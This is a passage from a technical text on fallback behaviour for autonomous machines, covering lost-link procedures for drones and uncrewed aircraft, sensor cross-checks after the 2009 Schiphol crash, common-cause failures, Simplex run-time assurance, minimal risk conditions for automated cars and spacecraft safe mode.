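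Bursts can also affect many agents at once. If a phone mast serving forty delivery robots fails, all forty timers run out within seconds of one another.

### The Amsterdam crash of 2009

Tests based on timing cannot detect a signal that arrives on schedule but is wrong. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traced the start of the accident to one faulty height reading.

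The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's journey to the ground and back. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter unless that altimeter marked its own data as unusable, in which case it switched to the right one. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and labelled it "normal", although the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. The autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it is designed to do when the aircraft is below 27 feet and about to touch down.

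Meanwhile, the autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path. In a human-factors report on the crash, Dekker (2023) points out that one automatic system was landing the aircraft while the other was still flying it towards the runway, and that the cockpit had no light or other direct warning of the altimeter fault.

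The crew did have indirect signs of the fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet, the landing-gear warning had sounded several times, and both pilots' displays showed "RETARD", meaning the autothrottle was in its landing mode. But the Dutch Safety Board (2010) explained that the fault was hard to spot because the aircraft was joining the descent path from above, when low thrust is normal. The crew noticed the falling speed only when the stall warning went off at 460 feet, and did not recover in time. The Board also criticised them for not watching the speed and for continuing an approach they should have abandoned at 1,000 feet, so the altimeter was not the only cause.

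The altimeter's self-test did not detect the fault, and the altimeter passed the same test again after the crash. Recorders on the same aircraft had captured 148 wrong height readings in the previous ten months, but pilots had reported only a few of them, and the airline did not use the recordings as a main source for maintenance. An operator that searches its logs for such readings can find a failing sensor between flights.

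### Catching a wrong signal

The simplest test compares two sensors that measure the same thing. The Boeing's altimeters differed by about 2,000 feet, so even a crude comparison would have exposed the fault. The autothrottle could then have switched itself off and alerted the crew, even though the comparison would not have shown which altimeter was wrong.

With three sensors, the software can use voting, and engineers often have it take the middle reading rather than the average. If the sensors read 1,998, 2,003 and −8 feet, the middle reading, 1,998, is close to the truth, but the average is 1,331. Voting works only if most of the sensors are right. If ice blocks two of them, or all three run the same faulty software, the result can be wrong.

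Software can also reject physically impossible readings, but a fixed range isn't always enough. The Boeing's altimeters accepted anything from −20 to 2,500 feet, so −8 passed, even though an aircraft on the ground should read between −2 and −6. Better limits depend on the situation. An aircraft can't be on the runway with its wheels up at 170 knots, and it can't drop from 2,000 feet to the ground in one second. The software could also have compared the reading with the pressure altimeter, which works on a different principle and so is unlikely to fail in the same way.

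None of these tests will reliably stop an attacker who sends a believable false command, such as an order to land in a field. To detect a false command, the agent needs to authenticate the message. The overseer's station and the agent share a secret key, which the station uses to calculate a short code from the contents of each message. The agent repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The message should also contain a counter or a time, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "land" command and send it again the next day.

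Authentication shows that a message came from someone with the key and that nobody altered it on the way, but the message can still be false. If the Boeing's left altimeter had authenticated its data, the autothrottle would still have received the same wrong reading of −8 feet.

### What an overseer's silence means

A drone that acts unless the overseer vetoes its plan treats silence as approval. But the overseer may be silent because they are busy with another drone, or the link may have failed before a veto could get through.

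Heartbeats remove some of the uncertainty by showing whether the link is working. But a computer sends them automatically, so they continue even when the overseer is away.

Requiring regular acknowledgements can reveal a lost signal. Jung and Nag propose this for changes to airspace restrictions. The traffic service sends the operator a status message at regular intervals, even if the message is only "no change". The operator's system then sends the drone a command, which can be empty, and the drone must acknowledge it. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, both the operator and the traffic service know that something has failed, because a working system would have replied by then.

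Software could handle that whole exchange, so it does not show that a person is paying attention. For that, the overseer has to respond personally, for example by pressing a "seen" button beside the drone's plan. The drone can then tell the cases apart:

| Heartbeats | Overseer's response | What the drone can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | "Seen", and no veto | The overseer has acknowledged the plan and let it stand |
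| Arriving | None | The link works, but nobody has acknowledged the plan |
| Stopped | None | The link is down, and the overseer may not have seen the plan |

Like approvals, acknowledgements are best kept for plans that could do serious harm. If fifty drones each asked for an acknowledgement every five minutes, the overseer would have to press a button every six seconds. A single check-in every few minutes can show the whole fleet that the overseer is present.

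An acknowledgement can also get lost. If the overseer presses "seen" and the message never arrives, the drone will wrongly conclude that nobody has looked. Asking the drone to confirm the acknowledgement doesn't fully solve this, because whichever side sends the last message can't be sure that it arrived. The designer therefore has to decide which mistake is less harmful. For a detour over a crowd, the drone should treat a missing acknowledgement as a missing approval, since an unnecessary delay is better than a flight that the overseer tried to stop.

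## Writing a ranked list of fallback actions

When a drone detects that its link is down, it needs an instruction to follow. A ranked fallback list is a set of actions that an agent tries in order when a primary signal fails. Designers write the list before the flight because nobody may be able to reach the drone later, and because other people need to know what it will do.

### What each entry contains

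An instruction such as "return to base" leaves out too much. It doesn't settle when the drone should give up on the link, what it should do if the battery can't cover the trip, or whether it should turn round again if the link comes back. A complete entry has seven parts. For a drone that hovers after losing its link, they could be:

- Trigger: no valid command has arrived for five seconds.
- Preconditions: the drone knows its position and has enough charge to hover and still get home.
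- Action: stop and hover at the present height.
- Time limit: 60 seconds.
- Condition for moving to the next entry: the time runs out, or a precondition stops being true.
- Condition for returning to normal: the link has worked without a break for five seconds and the pilot has sent Resume.
- Who is told: the pilot and the local drone traffic service.

The time limit and the condition for moving on are separate because the drone may have to stop hovering early, for example if a headwind means the trip home will use more battery.

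In the 2019 NASA demonstrations, operators filed contingency plans with the traffic service before flying. According to Jung and Nag, each plan included the reason for it, the action, a landing area if the action had a destination, and an altitude if the drone was going to circle or hover. Their list does not include how long the drone would wait before doing something else.

### PACE and ordinary backups

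US forces plan their communications with a scheme called PACE, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The primary method is the one people normally use, and the alternate does the same job about as well. The contingency method works but is slower or carries less, and the emergency method is a last resort that may carry only a simple signal. A drone company's plan might look like this:

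| Level | Method | Commands the pilot can send |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Mobile phone network | All |
| Alternate | Direct radio from a rooftop antenna | All, within range |
| Contingency | Satellite messages | Hold or Return, after a delay |
| Emergency | Separate low-speed radio | Land |

A PACE plan specifies the order of the backups and when to switch, and both ends know it, whereas a plain list may only name spare equipment. If the drone changes to satellite messages after 30 seconds while the pilot keeps calling on the rooftop radio, they won't make contact even if both systems are working. The plan also sets out what people can do at each level, so a pilot who is down to satellite messages knows not to attempt a detailed reroute. Planners try to choose methods that won't fail together, which rules out three phone networks that share a mast.

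PACE covers how to restore contact. A drone also needs a list of what to do while it is out of contact, and it has to follow both lists at once, trying each radio in turn while it hovers or flies home.

### From lost link to landing

The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025) defines lost link to include a brief interruption or complete loss of the uplink that carries commands or the downlink that carries the aircraft's status. The aircraft then makes "a predictable or planned maneuver".

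Skydio (2024), an American drone maker, describes that manoeuvre for its X10 drone:

1. The drone tries to reconnect and starts a timer, whose length the operator chose before the flight. The pilot sees an alert.
2. Until the timer runs out, a drone that was carrying out an automated task continues it. If the pilot was flying by hand, the drone stops and hovers.
3. When the timer runs out, the drone flies back, unless the operator has set it to go on hovering. It climbs to a preset height and takes a direct path. If satellite positioning isn't available, it can find its way with its cameras.
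4. It lands automatically. The landing place is the "Home Point" if the operator set one. Otherwise it is the last place where the drone was tracking a subject, or the take-off point if it had not tracked anything.

An operator should work through the list, including the choice of landing place, before every flight. If the drone was filming a boat and nobody set a Home Point, it could return to open water.

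Skydio's procedure ends with a landing and doesn't include flight termination. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) defines flight termination as deliberately ending a flight after an unrecoverable lost link, a loss of control or another failure that makes the flight unsafe. Depending on the aircraft, this can mean coming down in an empty field, cutting the engine or opening a parachute. Read literally, the glossary requires termination whenever the link can't be restored, even if the drone could fly home and land by itself. The more specific 2016 notice, which has since expired, asked for termination points chosen in advance for use when recovering the aircraft isn't feasible. It also listed the other minimum contents of a lost-link procedure: a route, places to circle, altitudes and communications procedures.

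*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes what large uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with airliners usually do when they lose their control link. The aircraft first continues as normal for a set "decision time" in case the link recovers. A 2020 working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere. The aircraft then changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells controllers that it has lost its link. It generally stays on its route for a while so that controllers can move other traffic before it diverts, circles or carries on to its destination. If the link comes back, the pilot and controllers still have to agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its original plan.

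### Why other people must be able to predict the fallback

A controller can't give instructions to an aircraft that has lost its link, so the controller has to move other aircraft out of its way. This is possible only if the controller knows where the aircraft without a link is going. In interviews that preceded the FAA's simulations, controllers cared more about knowing an aircraft's lost-link procedure than about what the procedure was. A mediocre route that everyone knows can therefore be safer than a better one that the aircraft computes in flight.

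The UAS in Controlled Airspace ARC's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), from a committee advising the FAA, recommended standard procedures for each phase of flight. It also proposed waiting points near airports, marked on charts, which controllers would not assign to crewed aircraft. These points were useful and fairly easy to manage in military trials, but only a few aircraft took part. Later exercises with controllers raised doubts about using the points where several aircraft might need to wait at once. The committee's simplest suggestion was to put the control station's telephone number in the flight plan so a controller could call the pilot.

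The FAA tested lost-link procedures in two simulations, each with ten working controllers. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) describes the one for the airspace around airports. In that simulation, the lost-link routes were part of published departure, arrival and approach procedures like those crewed aircraft already follow. Aircraft lost their links while departing, cruising or arriving. The controllers rated the procedures effective, and the study recommended that each airport keep its procedures consistent, even if they differ from those at other airports.

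The other simulation, reported in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), examined timing. Controllers managed high-altitude traffic over the western United States. When an aircraft lost its link, its transponder code changed to 7400. The controller received the aircraft's new route one or four minutes later, and the aircraft turned onto it after another two or four minutes. The route arrived through the controller's software, on paper or by radio from the pilot.

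The study recommends giving controllers the route within two minutes and avoiding a turn for at least four minutes after that. At the 330 knots of the simulated jets, an aircraft would fly 33 nautical miles in those six minutes. Nobody tested a two-minute wait for the route, and the study concludes that a wait of up to four minutes is acceptable, though shorter is better. The four-minute delay before a turn has more direct support, because many controllers hadn't finished entering the new route when aircraft turned after only two minutes. Nearly all entries took seven minutes or less, and the longest took over ten, so four minutes is a minimum, and seven would suit more controllers.

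The controllers' ratings were less clear. With the longer gap before the turn, they thought they had handled the lost aircraft slightly more safely (9.0 out of 10 compared with 8.7), but they rated the operation as a whole slightly less safe (8.4 compared with 8.7). How they received the route made a bigger difference. They gave software delivery 9.9 out of 10 for effectiveness, paper 7.2 and radio 4, because reading a route over the radio blocked the frequency, and they could mishear it or write it down wrongly. Even with software, one controller overlooked the small "T" on the screen that marked a new route and never entered the route. Only one aircraft lost its link at a time, and some controllers said real traffic could put them under more pressure.

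The researchers also chose to have the aircraft turn at a named point on its existing route rather than after a set time. With a timer, the turning point depends on the aircraft's speed and on when the link failed, so a controller can't tell exactly where the aircraft will turn. A designer can do the same for any entry in a list by having the agent change its behaviour at a place others can see on a map.

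The times given in this advice don't suit small drones. A delivery drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 5.4 kilometres in six minutes, which may be further than its whole trip. But the people who manage its airspace still need to know its route before it turns.

### RTCA DO-400

RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation, published standard lost-link procedures in 2023 as DO-400. According to Sakakeeny and colleagues, the document covers eight phases, from preflight to after landing, and gives separate actions for the aircraft, the remote pilot and air traffic control.

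An aircraft that loses its link while descending towards its destination should continue to the last point the controller cleared it to. If it is on a published arrival route, it should complete that route. It should then fly to the start of the approach named in its flight plan, follow that approach as published and land. A controller who has the flight plan can therefore work out the rest of the flight without contacting anyone.

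Publishing DO-400 as guidance did not make it an FAA rule. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link* reported that the FAA would first have to consider it formally. Martin Koschel of Reliable Robotics, who helped write DO-400, said that if designers and the FAA adopted it, operators would no longer need a separate waiver for each type of aircraft. It is unclear whether the FAA has taken that step. The FAA's instructions to air traffic staff, *14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations*, state that lost-link procedures vary by type of aircraft and that each authorisation must include them.

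RTCA's *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) pairs a forthcoming standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft with an FAA technical order, but a revised standard for ground-based command links has no FAA document assigned yet. Until the FAA adopts DO-400 by linking it to an FAA document, operators can follow it voluntarily but can't assume that every controller expects them to.

### Putting the entries in order

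A natural starting point is to rank actions by the harm they could do if they went wrong. Suppose a drone landing on unprepared ground injures someone once in 1,000 attempts, and one flying home without a link does so once in 100,000. Flying home should then come first. But if the battery is weak, the drone might have a 1 in 50 chance of falling on the way, and a fall over houses might injure someone one time in ten. The risk of flying home is then 1 in 500, which is higher than the risk of landing where it is. The list should therefore include a precondition that makes the drone skip the trip home and take the next action if the charge is too low.

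Actions that the drone can undo should generally come before those it can't. Many link losses last only seconds, and a drone that has hovered for ten seconds can resume its delivery, but one that has opened its parachute can't.

Waiting also uses time that later entries need. If a drone has six minutes of charge, is four minutes from home and needs one minute to land, it can hover for at most one minute before heading home. The designer can set each waiting limit by working backwards from the last safe moment to start landing. If a motor is failing, that moment may already have arrived, in which case the drone should skip every entry that involves waiting.

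Finally, an entry is useless if it depends on something that has already failed. Flying home depends on navigation, so Jung and Nag recommend giving poor navigation priority over a lost link. If a drone has both problems, it stops its lost-link procedure and handles the navigation problem. If navigation recovers in time, the drone resumes the lost-link procedure where it stopped.

### When fallbacks fail together

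Suppose a drone has three fallbacks, each of which fails 1% of the time when the drone needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose a tenth of each fallback's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time. The remaining 0.9% of failures are still independent, so the chance that all three fail is about:

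0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) = 0.0010007, or one in a thousand

The drone is a thousand times more likely to run out of fallbacks, although each one is as reliable as before. Adding more of them hardly helps:

| Number of fallbacks | Chance that all fail, no shared causes | Chance that all fail, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
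| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the designer keeps three fallbacks but cuts the portion of failures that come from shared causes from a tenth to a hundredth, the chance that all three fail drops to about 1 in 10,000. Removing shared causes therefore reduces the risk far more than adding a fourth fallback.

Nobody knows the shared portion exactly, but designers can find many of the causes by writing down what each entry needs. If hovering in place, flying home and diverting to another landing site all rely on satellite positioning, one jammer disables all three. Less obvious shared causes include a power cable, a software update and a map with the wrong building heights.

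### A complete list for a delivery drone

The following list is for a small drone that delivers parcels up to four kilometres from its base. It flies 60 metres above the ground at 15 metres per second, and a full battery lasts 20 minutes. It has two radios, a satellite receiver, a pressure sensor to measure height, downward cameras and a parachute. The operator has prepared landing sites so that one is always within a kilometre. The times in the list are examples that a real operator would adjust after test flights.

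| Entry and action | Trigger | Preconditions | Time limit and next entry | Return to normal | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continue on the route without delivering, and try the second radio | No valid command for 5 s | Good position | 30 s, then 2 | Automatic, after 5 s of steady link | Pilot |
| 2. Hover | Entry 1 ends without a link | Good position; charge to hover and then fly home | 60 s, then 3 | Steady link for 5 s and pilot's approval | Pilot, traffic service |
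| 3. Fly back along the same route and land at base | Entry 2 ends without a link | Good position; charge for the trip plus 3 min | Planned time plus 60 s, then 4 | As for 2 | Pilot, traffic service, base staff |
| 4. Land at the nearest prepared site | Entry 3 is impossible or overdue | Good position; charge for the trip plus 1 min | Planned time plus 60 s, then 6 | As for 2, until the descent starts | Pilot, traffic service, recovery crew |
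| 5. Stop, holding height by pressure sensor and place by camera | Fewer than 6 satellites during entries 1 to 4 | Cameras can see the ground | 10 s, then 6 | 8 satellites for 3 s, then back to the interrupted entry | Pilot and traffic service, if a radio works |
| 6. Find clear ground by camera and land | Entry 4 or 5 fails, position fails a third time, or 10 min have passed since the link failed | Cameras can see the ground | 120 s, then 7 | None; finish the landing | As for 5; people below, by lights and siren |
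| 7. Stop the motors and open the parachute | Entry 6 fails, or the drone loses control | At least 30 m above the ground | Ends the flight | None | People below, by siren; emergency services, by the operator |

If the drone can't meet an entry's preconditions, it moves straight to the next entry. For example, if it can't meet those for entry 2, it checks whether it can fly home.

Suppose the link fails when the drone is three kilometres out. It flies on for 35 seconds, to 3,525 metres, while it waits for a command and tries the other radio. It hovers for a minute and then heads home, a trip of just under four minutes. Ninety seconds into that trip, it loses its satellite position. It stops and uses its camera to hold its place for ten seconds, but the satellite position doesn't return, so it looks for clear ground and lands. If it had found none within two minutes, it would have used the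 parachute. Even then, it would have been in the air for less than nine minutes, so it would not have run out of battery.

The ground station's timer triggers the link alerts, but the station can't detect that the drone has also lost its position. Jung and Nag therefore recommend that the plan for a lost link also include the steps for poor navigation. In this case, when entry 3 begins, the traffic service should keep other drones away from the whole route home, because the drone could come down anywhere along it.

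Entries 5 and 6 can fail together because both need cameras that can see the ground. In thick fog the drone would go straight from losing its position to opening its parachute. If it came down at five metres per second in a wind of the same speed, it would drift 60 metres during the descent. Although the drone will hardly ever use the parachute, the last entry in the list, the operator should plan for it by grounding the fleet in fog and keeping everyday routes more than 60 metres from playgrounds and busy roads.

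### Testing the list

A drone can be following any of the seven entries, and its link, satellite position, cameras and battery can each be adequate or not. This gives 7 × 16 = 112 combinations, few enough to test every one in a simulator before the first flight. Some faults appear only when conditions change over time, so designers should also look for four problems.

A loop occurs when the list sends the drone back to an entry it has already tried. To find one, the designer can draw an arrow from each entry to every entry that can follow it. Here the arrows all lead down the list except at entry 5, which sends the drone back to whatever it was doing. If the satellite signal kept dropping out on the way home, the drone could go back and forth between entries 3 and 5 until its battery ran out. The rule about a third position failure prevents this. The ten-minute clock guards against loops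 the designer missed. The longest normal path, in which the drone flies all the way back, overruns and then diverts, takes just over nine minutes.

Impossible preconditions are easy to write by accident. If entry 5 required a steady position for 20 seconds before the drone could resume, the drone would never resume, because the entry lasts only ten seconds. The parachute needs 30 metres of height, so it can't help a drone that is about to land. Entry 6 should therefore begin at cruising height, and if someone walks on to the chosen spot, the drone should climb back to that height before trying another. A motor failure in the last 30 metres would still leave the drone with no fallback.

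Skydio's return settings let the operator choose how far the drone climbs above its current height. With a setting of 50 feet, a drone flying at 380 feet would rise to 430, above the 400-foot US limit for small drones. Large aircraft can face similar problems. Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed that an uncrewed cargo plane would need the most precise type of landing system, because nobody on board could look for the runway. At the Fort Worth airport they studied, only one end of one runway had that system, so a fallback list would have needed to specify that runway end as well as the airport.

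Rapid switching happens when a signal hovers around a threshold. If the drone stopped whenever it had fewer than six satellites and resumed at six, a count that alternated between five and six would make it stop and start every few seconds. The list avoids this by requiring eight satellites for three seconds before the drone resumes. Entry 1 keeps the drone on its route so that short gaps in the link don't cause the same trouble. If the drone turned back instead, then in a ten-second blackout it would turn after five seconds and fly 150 metres the wrong way before the link had been steady for five seconds and it turned round again.

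Returning to normal can be dangerous because, while the drone was out of contact, the traffic service may have given its route to another drone, and its battery may now have enough charge to get home but not to make the delivery. If the link comes back during entry 1, the drone can carry on without waiting for the pilot, since it never left its route. If the link comes back later, the drone should continue its fallback until the pilot has checked the route and the battery. It should also discard any command sent before the link came back, since an old Resume command could turn it round into traffic.

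## Safe states and operation with reduced capability

A drone that has stopped trying to reconnect still has to fly somewhere before it can land. Other machines can stop as soon as a part fails. This difference determines how much spare equipment a machine needs and what it can do as a last resort.

### Machines that can stop and machines that can't

A factory robot behind a fence can nearly always stop safely. When someone opens the gate or presses the emergency button, a safety circuit cuts power to the motors, and springs clamp the brakes onto the joints. The brakes need power to release, so a power cut also stops the arm. Engineers call this fail-safe design. But if the arm has pinned someone against a table, stopping keeps the person pinned, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

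An airliner in flight has to be fail-operational, which means it must keep working after a fault. It can climb on one engine if the other fails, and it carries several flight computers. Continuing to operate takes more equipment than stopping. A robot can stop when two sensors disagree, but an aircraft usually needs a third sensor to determine which reading to use.

The right response to a failure in the same machine can change within seconds from stopping to continuing with reduced capability. Before take-off, airline pilots calculate a decision speed for the runway. If an engine fails below that speed, they brake. Above it, too little runway remains to stop, so they take off and fly on the other engine.

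### Where and when a car can safely stop

A road vehicle can usually stop, but stopping may put it in danger. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the options for a car that has stopped itself. In a motorway lane, the case for moving it is strong because other traffic arrives so fast. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. In a town, traffic is slower and drivers are used to stopped vehicles, so the remote operator has more time to decide.

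Moving a faulty car from a lane to the shoulder can increase the danger. The operator's connection might drop halfway, or the fault might make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to going round a stationary car may also be confused when it starts to move. Even a car that has recovered completely may be safer staying on the shoulder, since it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill.

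Because the risk depends so much on the surroundings, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre can't count as minimising risk if the car performs it without analysing its surroundings.

Kröger and Brettin also worked through five causes of a stop, such as a power failure, in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. In most of the sequences of events they drew up, the car could stop safely. In a few, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. Brainstorming can show that such a sequence is possible but not how often it would happen.

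Sometimes the operator has only bad options, because the car is in an unacceptable place and moving it is too risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by keeping cars off roads where a stop would be unacceptable, even if the cars can drive well there. A company that followed this advice might avoid a long tunnel with no shoulder.

### A simple controller in reserve

The software that drives a car through a city is too complex for anyone to prove correct. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way to use such software safely, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three main parts:

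- a complex controller, which runs the machine in normal conditions;
- a simpler, trusted controller, which does less but which engineers have verified thoroughly;
- a monitor, which hands control to the trusted controller before it becomes too late for that controller to recover.

Sorting a list is an easy case. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a checker tests whether every item is present and in order. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list. This works because a badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it. Driving is harder because a car's movements can't be undone, so its monitor has to predict danger.

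An alternative is to have several teams write complex controllers and let the controllers vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's analysis of that idea: dividing the development effort between different versions can make a system more reliable or less so, depending on how the versions fit together. A simple, reliable core matters more than many different versions. That fits the earlier arithmetic on shared causes, in which a fourth fallback added almost nothing.

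Run-time assurance means checking a system while it operates and stepping in when necessary. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, applies it to aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from hitting the ground. Its trusted controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

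The trusted part can also be an escape path that the computer recalculates during operation and checks for safety. If it can't find a new safe path, it follows the last one that passed the check. Other designs adjust the complex controller's commands gradually instead of switching. This makes the motion smoother, but a switch to a single manoeuvre is easier to test.

### When the monitor has to switch

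Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The stopping distance is the distance the car covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking:

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

= 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 5)

= 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

The monitor has to switch while at least 30 metres remain. If it checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks, so it must switch at any check that finds less than 31.5 metres. If the sensor can also overstate the distance by two metres, the limit becomes 33.5 metres. The limit must be higher still if the complex controller could make the car speed up between checks.

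The limit also has to change with speed and with the road. This table assumes that rain halves the braking rate:

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road | Stopping distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 7.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 52.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |

If the engineers fixed the limit at 30 metres, the car would hit the obstacle in the rain at more than 10 metres per second. With a very large limit, though, the car would brake for obstacles that the complex controller was about to steer around.

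Simplex protects only against the dangers its monitor can measure. If the monitor and the complex controller use the same camera and the camera misses a pedestrian, neither will react. A rule about obstacles ahead also doesn't cover a lorry close behind or the risk of stopping on a railway crossing.

A machine can also pass every collision check and still fail its mission, as when a drone flies through clear air until it no longer has enough charge to get home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the check beyond collisions to the rest of the mission. Before the vehicle carries out a high-level command, the software tests whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

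### Minimal risk condition

*J3016* (2021), in which the engineering body SAE International sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car must also deal with its own failures.

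That edition leaves a level 4 car several choices:

- It can stop in its current path.
- It can leave the active lanes and then stop, for example on the shoulder.
- It can continue to a better place, such as its depot.

On the way, the car may limit its speed or its manoeuvres, which SAE calls "limp-home mode". It may also drive briefly in conditions it was not designed for. If a failure disables the automated driving system completely, a separate vehicle function can bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls that a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as the driving system reaching a minimal risk condition.

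SAE replaced the 2021 edition of J3016 in September 2026. In its summary of the new edition, SAE International's *SAE J3016* (2026) describes level 4 as driving in defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", but states that these short descriptions are not the definitions of the levels. United Nations negotiators had already moved to similar language. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the UN's draft regulation with fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition. "Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal", since a car can reduce a risk without minimising it.

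According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN's proposed guidance also allows the car to stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it may have its hazard lights flashing.

### Should the definition have a floor?

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thinks the definition needs a minimum standard. Writing for Stanford CIS (2022), he proposed separating the attainable condition from the expected condition. The attainable condition is the best the car can manage with whatever is still working. The expected condition is what a properly working driving system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road, which is a stop outside the active lanes unless the vehicle or the road prevents it.

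If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the standard. If a deer smashes the car's sensors, the wheels and the road are still fine, but the driving system can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, and it should do so, but Smith would count this as a failure of the driving system.

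He mainly argues that the definition becomes circular without a minimum standard. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop a car can manage, a car that can only stop in its lane always reaches one. It would qualify as level 4, although stopping in the lane when the driver doesn't respond has long been typical of level 3. A company could also lower the standard for its own cars by leaving out a backup power supply.

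Smith returned to the point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo's robotaxis stopped in San Francisco intersections during a power cut. Smith wrote that a car is arguably level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in live traffic in a way a human driver would not.

One defense of SAE's wording is that J3016 is a classification, not a safety standard, as SAE states in its summary of the 2026 edition. The levels describe which jobs the designers gave to the person and which to the car, regardless of how well the car does its jobs. On this view, a rule about acceptable stopping places belongs in a safety regulation.

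The defender can add that where a car stops is only part of the risk. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that also takes into account how often a car stops and how quickly someone resolves the stop. Suppose a minute in a live lane is 20 times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder. Over 1,000 hours, one car stops once in its lane for two minutes, and another stops ten times on the shoulder for 30 minutes each. If a minute on the shoulder counts as one unit of risk, the first car accumulates 40 units and the second 300, so the first car is safer even though it breaks Smith's rule.

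Smith also concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a car designed from the start to drive itself.

These replies show that a floor isn't enough to make a car safe, but they don't remove the circularity. SAE's 2021 edition seems to use "minimal risk condition" in both of Smith's senses. It allows a level 4 car to reach one by stopping in its path. But it also describes level 3 cars that can reach one only when there is a clear shoulder, which makes little sense if any stop counts. The label for failure mitigation doesn't settle the matter either, because whether the same stop in the same lane counted would then depend on which computer applied the brakes.

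The lack of a minimum standard can also affect what regulators learn about. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the UN's reporting rules, notes that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and does not define such a place. Unless this changes, a company's cars could regularly stop in live traffic lanes without the company reporting any failures of this kind. Regulators could fix this without changing J3016 by listing unacceptable stopping places for each type of road and requiring companies to record where each car stopped, for how long and why.

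### Spacecraft safe mode

Most of a spacecraft's work can be postponed, so when its software detects a serious fault, it enters safe mode and does only what it needs to survive and stay in contact. It stops its planned commands and switches off its science instruments and other nonessential equipment. It keeps running its computer, its temperature control, a radio and the system that controls which way it points. A solar-powered spacecraft turns its panels towards the Sun, and the radio often switches to a slow signal that doesn't need precise aiming.

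Safe mode works because the spacecraft can stay in it for a long time. In this mode, it uses less power than it collects or generates, and it makes few decisions that could go wrong. If engineers can't get a command through, the command-loss timer described earlier starts the search for a working radio.

Engineers restore control in steps. They first read the spacecraft's status reports and find the cause of the fault. They then correct it, restart equipment in a planned order, and load a new sequence of commands. The spacecraft doesn't resume the old sequence, because the time for many of those commands has passed and one of them may have caused the fault.

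NASA's New Horizons spacecraft entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Its main computer was compressing images while storing the commands for the flyby, and the two jobs overloaded it. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, and controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes. Radio signals took about nine hours to make the round trip, but science observations resumed on 7 July.

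During the flyby itself, safe mode would have been the wrong response. The spacecraft would pass Pluto only once, and waiting even a day would have lost most of what it was sent to collect. The engineers therefore accepted a greater risk to the spacecraft and set it up so that, after a fault during those few days, it would try to recover and rejoin its schedule instead of waiting for Earth.

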